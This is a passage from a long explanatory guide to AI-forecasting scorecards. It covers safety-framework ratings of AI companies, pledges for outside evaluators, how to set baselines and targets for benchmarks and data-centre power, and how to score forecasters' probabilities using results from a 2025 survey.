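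Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings. Low scores in these ratings are easy to misread because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best provision any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion would still score only 51%, which makes 51% a more realistic target for a scorecard than 100%.

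### How weights and judgement change the result

The study ranks Meta slightly above Google DeepMind, while the index puts Google DeepMind well ahead. Stelling and colleagues attribute such differences to what each method rewards. Meta's framework contained more explicit commitments on risk modelling and on monitoring models after release. The index also gives credit for safety research, test results and whistleblower protection, and accounts for reported harms.

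The study's ranking also depends on its weights. Meta leads Google DeepMind by 21% to 20%, but if the measures for treating risk counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by about 22% to 21%. If governance counted half as much, OpenAI would overtake Anthropic, by 33% to 32%. Nobody has an objective way to choose these weights, so a gap of one or two points on a scorecard should count for little.

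The index's small changes deserve similar caution. OpenAI lost 0.03 points, but that took it below 2.3, the minimum for a C+. (The summer edition lists it as C in the tables and C+ in the text.) If one of seven reviewers graded every domain one step lower, a company's overall score would fall by about 0.04. Two of the winter edition's eight reviewers had left by summer, and one new reviewer had joined. The institute had also added indicators for safety incidents and military use, so the editions aren't fully comparable.

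Larger changes can have several causes too. For the first time, xAI didn't return the Future of Life Institute's survey, so part of its fall could reflect missing information. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor disclosure from poor practice. But the panel also cited serious reported harms, including the use of Grok to make sexual images of minors.

Pause commitments need a separate row because a broader grade can hide the weakening of one. The panel criticised Anthropic's retreat from its pledge, and one reviewer thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− between the two editions, and its overall score barely moved. The institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened their pause commitments.

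The two gradings aren't independent evidence about frameworks, because the institute took its indicators for that domain from SaferAI and used some of SaferAI's evidence. They also cover different versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's 34% is for version 2.2, while the institute considered version 3.0 for its summer index. The study gives G42's governance score as 38% in the results table and 42% in the discussion, so a resolution rule should name the table as well as the edition. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so whoever maintains the signposts should look for newer scores before copying these.

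Companies can object that outsiders grade them only on what they publish, and that their internal practices may be better. Stelling and colleagues accept this possibility, but argue that companies should document those practices publicly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also objects that fixed thresholds could disadvantage a company if its competitors accept weaker safeguards. But if every company measures its own risk against its competitors', one company lowering its standard can lead the others to lower theirs.

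### Voluntary pledges and legal duties

The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and six signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu (Z.ai), had not published frameworks when Stelling and colleagues did their study. Two sets of promises from September 2026 are also voluntary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. On 29 September, six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

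A legal duty has a firmer date to enter in a row, and a body that can enforce the duty. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among state laws that are in force or due to take effect. A law can take effect in stages, so the keeper of a row on SB 315 should copy the date of the specific duty from the statute.

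The EU's AI Act set August 2025 as the start of duties for developers of general-purpose models, and August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers of the riskiest models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, under which they supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. The duties apply even to developers who don't sign, and signing is voluntary, so a refusal to sign shouldn't be recorded as a refusal to comply. Legal deadlines also need a change log because they can move. Those for a separate category, "high-risk" uses such as hiring, have already moved to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

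Laws also change what a published framework shows about a company. A company that published one in 2024 showed some willingness to commit itself, but a company that publishes one under a legal duty may only be obeying the law. Once a law requires publication, the rows on thresholds, actions and outside checks are more informative than publication itself. California's SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fines give companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to make them vaguer.

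### When a company declares a dangerous capability

OpenAI rates some risks from its models as "High" or "Critical". It first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026, as a precaution, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level. Such a declaration is evidence about capability, because the company thinks the model may be able to do serious harm, and about safety practice, because the company ran the tests and published an inconvenient result.

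A company's silence is harder to interpret than a declaration, because it depends on how likely the company is to declare a real crossing. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of having crossed a threshold, and no company ever declares a crossing by mistake. Silence from a company that would declare 90% of real crossings lowers the chance to 9%, but silence from one that would declare 30% lowers it only to 41%.

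Williams and Freund report that Anthropic saw this incentive problem in its own policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with a higher one. A signpost based on when Anthropic would declare the old threshold crossed could then no longer be resolved.

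A scorecard should therefore split each declaration into two rows. The capability row should use test results, preferably from an outside evaluator, and the safety row should record whether the company had the safeguards its framework required at that level. If a company changes the definition of a level, or removes a risk category as OpenAI did with persuasion, whoever maintains the scorecard has to mark a break in the series.

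### A model row on embedded evaluators

"Embedded evaluator" could describe anything from a team with months of access to internal models to a consultant given only office space. The row below is for Anthropic, and OpenAI's pledge would need its own row with the same rule. The forecaster, probability, deadline and rule are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signpost | An outside evaluator works inside Anthropic and reports publicly |
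| Unit | Met or not met |
| Source | The evaluator's own published report |
| Baseline | 12 September 2026: pledged, with no report yet under the pledge |
| Target | Met by 30 June 2027 |
| Probability | 55% (J. Doe, 1 December 2026) |
| Current reading | Not met. METR's October 2026 assessment followed 11 weeks at the company |
| Change log | No changes |

The target is met only if the evaluator's published report shows that all of these conditions hold:

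1. **Independence:** The evaluator has no financial interest in Anthropic, and the individual reviewers have neither a financial interest nor close personal relationships there. The report discloses any payment for the work.
2. **Access:** Between 1 July 2026 and the deadline, the evaluator's staff spend at least 90 days in total working at the company, with access to its most capable internal model.
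3. **Publication:** The evaluator publishes its conclusions by the deadline. Anthropic may redact confidential details but can't veto or rewrite the conclusions, and the report marks every redaction.
4. **Content:** The report names the safety commitments the evaluator checked, gives a verdict on each and lists any access that Anthropic refused.

Within 30 days of the deadline, the keeper decides whether the target was met, using only documents published by then. If the evaluator and Anthropic disagree about access, the keeper accepts the evaluator's account. If a condition remains unclear, two outsiders named in advance decide, and if they disagree, the target counts as missed. The target also counts as missed if Anthropic withdraws the pledge. The row is void only if Anthropic stops developing frontier models before the deadline.

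The independence condition is based on Anthropic's rules for outside reviewers of its Risk Reports. The publication condition rules out the kind of approval OpenAI had over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic come to 77 days, which is too short on its own to meet the time requirement. Two more weeks would be enough, but METR would still have to report on named commitments as well as the speed of research. The rule allows heavy redactions, like those in METR's October assessment, as long as the report marks them. A keeper who wants to know whether outsiders can verify the conclusions therefore needs a second row on how much of the evidence is public.

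## Setting baselines and targets

*AI 2027* set a target of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for mid-2025. The best score was 74.5%, according to *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), a review by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. Counting from the scenario's starting point of 72%, AI had covered 2.5 of 13 points, or 19% of the distance. Counting from 55%, the record before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, it had covered 19.5 of 30 points, or 65%. Changing only the baseline makes progress look moderately slow instead of almost stalled.

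### What a baseline has to specify

A baseline needs a date, a source, a version of the measure, an uncertainty range and a statement of whose systems it covers. If any of these is missing, readers can later mistake a change in measurement for a change in AI.

In the 2025 AI forecasting survey, the year's gain on FrontierMath depends on whose tests set the baseline. The updated baseline of 24% came from OpenAI's own tests of o3, but the final score of 40.7% came from tests by Epoch AI. o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was 18.7%. The gain was therefore about 17 points from OpenAI's baseline and 22 points from Epoch AI's.

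Versions matter because some benchmarks change while keeping their name. OSWorld's maintainers update it continuously, and one update in July 2025 changed most of its tasks. About 10% of tasks also depend on live web pages. The survey's baseline of 24.5% and its final score of 72.6% therefore come from partly different tests. A keeper can check how much the changes affect scores by running an old model on the new version.

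Some baselines are guesses, and giving them as ranges shows this. The AI Futures Project rates AI's contribution to AI software research as behind the scenario's pace, mainly because it now thinks AI was contributing less in early 2025 than it originally estimated. Its current estimates for the end of 2025 are about the same as its original estimates for the start of the scenario. Much of the shortfall therefore existed before the scenario began.

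Even a measured baseline may need correcting. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026), a public change log, lists new construction separately from revisions of earlier estimates. On 28 October 2026, a revision raised the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene from 421 to 618 megawatts. Four days later, new construction raised it to 824. Construction had increased capacity by a third, but comparing 824 with 421 would suggest that the site had nearly doubled. If the revision also applies to the baseline's date, whoever maintains the baseline should correct it and leave the old figure in the change log.

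### A stale baseline in the 2025 survey

The survey asked forecasters to predict the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. It gave them a baseline of $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. By the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's was about $0.9 billion, so the correct baseline was about $6.4 billion plus xAI's revenue.

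Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the outdated baseline gives $14.1 billion, and tripling the correct one gives $19.2 billion. Actual revenue was $30.4 billion. Using the correct baseline would have closed $5.1 billion of the $16.3 billion gap, or about 31%. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold instead of threefold.

The median forecast of $16 billion, 3.4 times the stale baseline, leads to a similar conclusion. The same multiple of the correct baseline would have given $21.8 billion, closing about 40% of the gap to $30.4 billion. The stale figure also distorts later calculations of growth, since $30.4 billion is about 6.5 times $4.7 billion. An old baseline can therefore make forecasters look too cautious and the industry's growth look faster than it was.

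The survey first gave 55% as the best SWE-bench score, then updated this baseline to o3's 71.7% several weeks after the survey's release, while people were still answering. Some forecasters still started from 55% in their explanations, so the median combined answers based on different baselines. The lower baseline probably pulled some forecasts down, but the median forecast of 88% was still above the final score of 80.9%.

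Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes a similar problem in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Participants forecast the lowest future price of a fixed amount of computing speed. Some used outdated prices and unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in the future than it already did, even though they may have expected prices to fall.

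To prevent this, a keeper can print each baseline's date beside the figure and check the figure on the day forecasting opens. If a new record appears during forecasting, the keeper should record which forecasts came before it and ask those forecasters whether they want to revise.

### The best public system or the best internal one

Companies usually finish a model some time before they release it, so "the best AI system" can have two baselines, one for the best released model and one for the best internal model. Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, write that a few months often pass between internal results and release, partly because of safety testing.

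Suppose the best public model has a time horizon of 10 hours, horizons double every four months, and the best internal model is four months ahead. Then the internal baseline is 20 hours. If the person maintaining the tracker uses a public model for the baseline and an internal model for a later measurement, the tracker will show one more doubling than actually occurred.

A published score can also belong to a model the public can't use. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. At the end of 2024, the SWE-bench record was therefore 71.7% among announced models and 55% among models anyone could use. Either figure would have been a valid baseline, as long as the current reading followed the same rule.

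Forecasters may overlook the distinction between released and unreleased models even when the resolution rule covers it. The 2022 tournament's question about spending on the largest AI experiment included unreleased models, but Hadshar found that forecasters didn't mention them. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accurate forecasts, gave a median prediction of $35 million by the end of 2024. Ajeya Cotra, whose own forecasts Hadshar compared with the tournament's, expected the most expensive training run to be for an unreleased model and such runs to cost two to eight times as much as those for released models. If the superforecasters were considering only released models, that adjustment alone would raise their median to between $70 million and $280 million.

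For most capability rows, the best public system is a better choice than the best internal one because outsiders can retest it. The best internal system can have a second row, where the entry may often be "no public reading".

### Four origins of a target

A target can come from a trend, a scenario, a threshold or a pledge. The row should record which one, because the origin determines what missing the target means.

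| Origin | Example | What a miss suggests | Other possible reason for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend | The largest data centre's power capacity keeps doubling every year | Growth has slowed | The trend rested on too few data points |
| Scenario | SWE-bench Verified reaches 85% by mid-2025, as in *AI 2027* | Events are slower than in the scenario, or are taking another path | The authors misjudged one number |
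| Threshold | An AI system matches a skilled person on OSWorld by a set date | The capability hasn't arrived yet | The keeper chose an arbitrary deadline |
| Pledge | A company opens a promised site on time | The company is late or has changed its plans | Permits or equipment held it up |

Meeting a trend target shows only that growth continued at its earlier rate. That can still be important, because steady exponential growth produces large changes, but it isn't evidence of acceleration.

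Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that *AI 2027* depicts roughly what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, and that their median dates for AGI were somewhat later. Missing a target from the scenario therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they were wrong about when AGI will arrive. A scorecard that treats the scenario's figures as their median forecasts will make them look overconfident. Labeling the target "scenario" and recording their medians in a separate field avoids this.

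A target taken from a scenario must also measure the same thing as the row it appears in. In *AI 2027*, the leading company has 2 gigawatts of computing power online in late 2025, spread across a network of sites. OpenAI's total capacity at the end of that year was 1.9 gigawatts, so the target would be nearly met in a row on a company's total power. In a row on single sites, it would be missed by a wide margin, because the largest single site had only 626 megawatts.

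A threshold helps readers interpret a score, but sources can differ on where it lies. One footnote to *AI 2027* gives 70% as the OSWorld score of a typical skilled non-expert, while another treats 80% as equivalent to such a person. The best AI score at the end of 2025 was 72.6%, which is above the first threshold but below the second. A target of "human level" should therefore state the exact percentage and cite the study it comes from.

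Pledges are mainly evidence about the people who make them. A company that opens a data centre a year late may have had trouble with its grid connection while its models improved as fast as ever. Companies also choose what to promise, so a kept promise may only mean that it was easy to keep.

### Growth, logarithms and ceilings

For a quantity that grows by a steady factor, a trend target comes from one formula:

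target = baseline × (growth factor per year)^years

If the source gives a doubling time instead, the yearly growth factor is 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months). A doubling time of 10 months means growth of 2.3 times a year, and one of 20 months means about 1.5 times. The growth rate must be for the same quantity as the baseline. For example, Epoch AI found a doubling time of seven months for computing capacity at a single site, which means growth of 3.3 times a year. Applying that rate to electric power would set the target far too high.

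A growing quantity is best plotted on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples and steady growth is a straight line. Suppose a signpost should rise from 1,000 to 4,000 in two years. At steady growth, it reaches 2,000 after one year. A straight line on an ordinary scale would put it at 2,500, so a signpost exactly on trend would look behind.

Benchmark scores need different treatment because they have a ceiling. RE-Bench scores the starting code's performance as 0 and human experts' performance as 1, so a score can exceed 1. But each of its seven tasks has a maximum, and the average of those maximums is 1.82. Some forecasters in the 2025 survey predicted scores above that, probably because they hadn't considered the limit. Doubling the baseline of 0.61 every year would give 1.22 after one year and 2.44 after two, which is impossible.

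When a score is near its ceiling, the share of unsolved problems can be a better guide than the score. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 left 28.3% of problems unsolved. To reach the median forecast of 88%, developers had to cut that share by 58%, but they cut it by about a third.

The practical ceiling can also be below 100%, because some questions are faulty. Epoch AI thought that 5 to 10% of SWE-bench Verified was flawed, but a later audit by OpenAI suggests that the problem is larger. *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, in The Decoder, reports that the audit found faulty tests in at least 59% of the 138 problems it checked. That is about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model can still score above about 84%, since it may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions if it saw the problem in training, but such a score is weaker evidence of coding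 ability.

### A worked row for the largest data centre

In early September 2026, the largest AI data centre by electric power was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with about 946 megawatts of capacity for its computing hardware. The target is for the end of 2027, about 1.33 years later.

The growth rate comes from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They fitted a trend to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they started operating. The power these systems needed grew 2.0-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.6 to 2.2. The trend target is therefore:

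946 × 2^1.33 ≈ 2,380 megawatts, or about 2.4 gigawatts

The baseline is now out of date because Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site reached 1,037 megawatts on 19 October. The table repeats the calculation from the old and new baselines, using a slower and a faster growth rate from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Target from 946 MW (early September 2026) | Target from 1,037 MW (19 October 2026) |
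|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Fit that includes planned sites, after the slowdown it finds | 1.6 GW | 1.7 GW |
| 2.0 times | Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.4 GW | 2.4 GW |
| 2.3 times | Record-setting sites since mid-2024 | 2.9 GW | 2.8 GW |

The middle target barely changes because the record rose by 9.6% in those seven weeks, almost exactly the increase that yearly doubling would produce. The choice of growth rate matters much more. None of the three rates is certain, and the fastest is based on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by breaking its own record. When Epoch AI simulated errors in the dates and power estimates of those six records, the estimated growth rate ranged from 1.5 to 2.9 times a year.

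The target also depends on the baseline date. Colossus 2 had reached 946 megawatts on 15 June, so the figure was almost three months old when it was read in September. If capacity doubles yearly, a baseline date of 15 June gives a target of 2.8 gigawatts, while the September date gives 2.4. A keeper can use either the date of the record or the date of the reading, but has to apply the same rule at every update.

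"On trend" can also mean either staying on the original trend line or restarting the trend from a record already above that line. Pilz and colleagues extended their trend to 9 gigawatts in June 2030. On that line, power at the end of 2027 would be 1.6 to 1.9 gigawatts, depending on whether it doubles every 12 or 13 months (the paper mentions both). These figures include cooling and other overhead. The 2.4-gigawatt target covers only computing hardware, which corresponds to 2.9 to 3.3 gigawatts for a whole site. The target is higher because it restarts the trend from the higher record.

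This matters because Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 megawatts, or about 2.1 gigawatts with overhead, in February 2027. That would beat the original line at the end of 2027 but miss the restarted target. The next record on Epoch AI's construction schedule is Meta's Hyperion site, with 1,676 megawatts on 1 January 2028, one day after the deadline. The schedule's dates are accurate to within six months only about 80% of the time, so a small delay or an early finish could change the row.

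If the schedule holds, the status label on this row will also change without any news. Colossus 2 would be ahead of the restarted trend in February, at 1,531 megawatts, but would fall behind in mid-May, when the trend passes that level. Power capacity at a single site rises in steps, so a status label is more useful at the deadline than between steps.

The largest sites go from empty land to operation in less than two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. A site due to reach 2.4 gigawatts by the end of 2027 would therefore probably already be under construction, and Epoch AI thinks it has found most of the sites that will set records through 2028. The current schedule falls short of the trend target, so the target looks likely to be missed. That information belongs in the forecaster's probability, because if the keeper lowered the target to match the schedule, the row would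 no longer test whether the trend continues. A second target of 1.5 gigawatts could track the schedule, which may also change. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have the computing power of 1.4 million H100 chips in 2026, but a June 2026 schedule put it at 1.1 million in July.

With these choices written down, the row might look like this. The resolution rule is invented.

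| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Signpost | Power capacity of the largest operating AI data centre |
| Unit | Megawatts for computing hardware, excluding cooling |
| Baseline | 1,037 (New Carlisle, 19 October 2026); 80% range about 740 to 1,450 |
| Source | Epoch AI's data-centre dataset, version of 6 November 2026 |
| Target | 2,380 by 31 December 2027 |
| Origin of target | Trend of 2.0 times a year, restarted from the baseline |
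| Other growth rates | 1,690 at 1.5 times a year; 2,820 at 2.3 times |
| Resolution rule | Epoch AI's estimate, as published on 31 March 2028, of capacity operating at the deadline |
| Change log | Baseline of 946 (early September 2026) replaced after New Carlisle's expansion |

The uncertainty in the baseline carries over to the target. If the true baseline is between 740 and 1,450 megawatts, a yearly doubling gives a target between 1.7 and 3.3 gigawatts. Some of this error may cancel out if the same site still holds the record in 2027 and Epoch AI's estimates of it are off by the same factor both times. The error is less likely to cancel out if a different site takes the lead.

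### A target drawn wrongly

An error in a target can distort an assessment of progress as much as an error in measurement. The AI Futures Project originally published a graph of the coding time horizons it would expect if AI progressed at the speed of *AI 2027*. The curve contained an error and didn't match a central forecast from the group's own model. The 80% time horizon measured by METR later grew at 0.66 times the pace of the curve but 1.04 times the pace of the model's central forecast, so progress looked about a third slower than the scenario when compared with the curve and slightly faster when compared with the forecast.

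Both figures rest on the same view of what AI can do. A reader who saw only the first would conclude that AI progress was a third slower than in the scenario, and one who saw only the second would conclude that it was on schedule. The AI Futures Project reported both figures and plotted both curves on the same graph, so readers can see how much the correction matters.

Even with the drawing corrected, the target depends on which model is used. The original model's central forecast for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 is about three work weeks. In the group's newer model, a path designed to match the speed of *AI 2027* reaches about a year by then. If a working year has 50 weeks, the second target is about 17 times the first, or four doublings. At one doubling every four months, the two targets for the same scenario and date are 16 months of progress apart. A row with "*AI 2027* pace"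 as its target therefore has to name the model and its version.

Keepers can catch some of these errors before publishing by including the formula and a table of values with every curve, and asking someone else to recalculate a few points. If someone finds an error later, the old target should stay in the row beside the corrected one. Readers can then use the published curve to judge what the forecasters told the public, and the corrected one to see how reality compares with their model. A correction deserves particular scrutiny if it comes after the results and improves the forecasters' record, even when it is right.

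## Recording and scoring forecasters' probabilities

Once a target's deadline has passed, readers can score the probability a forecaster gave it. To score it fairly, they need to know who made the forecast, when, and what the forecaster was assuming.

### What belongs with a forecast

A yes-or-no target needs only one probability. For a quantity, a few quantiles are more useful than a single estimate because they show how uncertain the forecaster is. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 AI forecasting survey, published forecasts for the end of the year in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her median for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $110 billion. Her 20th percentile was $60 billion and her 80th percentile was $300 billion, which means she gave revenue a 20% chance of exceeding $300 billion.

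The date of a forecast shows what information the forecaster had. Cotra made her forecasts for 2025 on 13 December 2024, about a week before OpenAI announced o3 and the best FrontierMath score jumped from about 2% to 24%. Ranking her against people who answered the survey after the announcement would be unfair. According to Epoch AI, the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the final score, and the median forecast made afterwards was about 10% above it. The overall median was almost exactly right, probably in part because these errors offset each other.

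Some forecasts also depend on a condition. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Its documentation had implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, although some of its forecasters had excluded them.

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2030 if nobody slows AI down and a 20% chance if somebody does. If she thinks a slowdown is 30% likely, her overall probability is 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 20%, or 41%, so a scorecard that shows 50% without the condition overstates her forecast.

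If a slowdown happens, nobody can score the 50%, because its condition failed. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains that prediction markets rarely offer conditional questions, partly because they would have to refund everyone's money when a condition fails. The post also points out that conditional forecasts don't answer causal questions. For example, governments might restrict AI mainly when it is advancing quickly. Forecasters could then correctly give rapid progress a higher probability with restrictions than without them, even if the restrictions slowed progress.

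### Why "high confidence" is not enough

Cotra wrote that she was "pretty sure" AI couldn't yet do five particular tasks but "probably" would by the end of 2026. One reader might take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. She then gave a number, about 80%, which anyone can score.

"High confidence" is even more ambiguous, because it can describe how likely the event is or how strong the evidence is. A forecaster can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or think a company is 90% likely to miss a deadline on the basis of one rumour. A scorecard can include a note on the quality of the evidence, but the probability field needs a number.

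Uncertainty about a measurement differs from the probability of a future event. METR's 95% interval of 5 to 40 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol describes a test that METR had already run, not the chance that some model will pass 40 hours by December. Cotra separated the two in her forecast of the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report in 2026. Her median was 24 hours. Her 80th percentile was a horizon too long for METR to measure precisely, though she guessed that the true value would be around 40 hours. A row on METR's published figure needs a different probability from a row on the underlying ability, because METR might not publish a figure.

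### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.3², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. The main alternative is the logarithmic score. In the version where lower is better, the formula is:

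logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, event doesn't happen | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21. If she exaggerates and says 90%, her expected score worsens to 0.25. If errors were not squared, she would do better by exaggerating, because her expected error would be 0.42 if she said 70% but 0.30 if she said 100%.

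The scoring rules differ most in how they penalize confident mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports early results from its 2022 tournament of 169 domain experts and superforecasters. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, which it did that month. The superforecasters' Brier score was 14% worse than the experts' (0.95 against 0.84), and their logarithmic score was 54% worse (3.77 against 2.45). The logarithmic score is therefore better at separating forecasters of rare events, but it gives an infinite penalty for a single forecast of 0% if the event happens. A record keeper who uses it should refuse forecasts of exactly 0% or 100%.

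Quantiles need a different rule, called pinball loss. For an 80th percentile, the penalty is 0.8 points for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the forecast and 0.2 points for each unit by which it falls short. With revenue measured in billions of dollars, Cotra's 80th percentile of $300 billion would receive a penalty of 80 points if revenue turned out to be $400 billion, and 20 points if it turned out to be $200 billion. This asymmetry encourages forecasters to report the value they expect the outcome to exceed a fifth of the time.

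A forecaster's score means little unless you know how hard the questions were. *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, reports a Brier score of about 0.039 for superforecasters on one set of market questions and 0.059 for the best AI. Both are much better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by always saying 50%. But on events that happen 5% of the time, always saying 5% scores about 0.048 and requires no knowledge of the individual questions. Forecasters' scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions at about the same time.

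### Why a dozen rows can't show calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. Calibration is only part of accuracy, because a forecaster who gives every event the same probability, equal to the long-run average frequency of such events, is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish likely events from unlikely ones.

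Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to each of 12 independent targets. If each target's true chance is 70%, there is an 80% chance that between 7 and 10 will be met. The chance of a result in that range is still 38% if the true chance is only 50%, and 34% if it is 90%. Twelve targets therefore can't reliably distinguish a good forecaster from a badly overconfident or underconfident one. Measuring the true rate to within five percentage points would take about 320 forecasts at 70%. Most scorecards would need even more, because they include related targets that are met or missed together.

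Scores from small samples of forecasts are also sensitive to how someone grades them. In August, Cotra checked ten of her forecasts for 2026 (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She had put five at about 80% and five at about 20%. AI had already beaten two Pokémon games and solved the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, both from the 80% group. It was nowhere near organising a 100-guest wedding, which was in the 20% group. She couldn't settle whether AI could organise a child's birthday party, and the two AI models she used to help grade the forecasts gave different answers.

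Cotra's hardest case to score was a 20% forecast that AI would write a paper good enough for a top mathematics or theoretical computer science venue. AI agents had solved more than a dozen open problems, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. The forecast's Brier score is 0.64 if the event counts as having happened and 0.04 if not. The choice changes the average for all ten forecasts by 0.06, which is large when a perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect an average of 0.16. Cotra also thought she had set the two video targets, a coherent four-minute video and a festival-quality film of over ten minutes, too close together, so readers learn little more from the pair than they would from one.

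EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events occurred, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. A platform's good overall calibration is therefore only limited evidence that its AI forecasts are well calibrated.

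### A hit rate without probabilities

The State of AI Report (2026) has one of the longest public records of AI predictions. Of 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it graded 33 as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses, a score of 48% if only full hits count, or 57% with half credit for partial ones. The latest ten had 2 hits, 5 partial hits and 3 misses, which gives 20%, 45% or 70% if partial hits get no credit, half credit or full credit. The report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for each verdict and never edits the original wording.

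Because the report gives no probabilities, its 48% hit rate can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated. They were if they thought each prediction was about 50% likely, but they were overconfident if they thought 80%. The forecasters object to being compared with a coin flip because many of their predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. This is a fair point, since a 48% hit rate would be impressive for events that had a 20% chance. But nobody recorded probabilities at the time, and estimates made now would be biased by hindsight.

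The record still helps show where the authors go wrong. For predictions from 2018 to 2024, they scored 75% on industry and 63% on research with half credit, but only 44% on hardware and 38% on both investment and geopolitics. Many misses were right about the direction but too early. For example, they predicted in 2023 that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. They graded this a miss after a year, but it later happened. If they had given probabilities for one, two and three years, readers could have told whether the authors had misjudged the trend or only its timing.

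### The 2025 AI forecasting survey

AI Digest's 2025 survey asked for probabilities and medians. It drew 421 respondents, mainly through the organization's posts on X and monthly newsletter, so they are not a representative sample of AI experts. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

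Respondents could also add 80% intervals. The last column of the table shows how many of these intervals contained the outcome.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Baseline | Median forecast | Outcome | 80% intervals containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60; 0.61 after o3 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%; 71.7% after o3 | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
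| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2%; 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 57.7% |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% to 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 73.0% |
| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk level to medium | Low | 60% | Yes | – |
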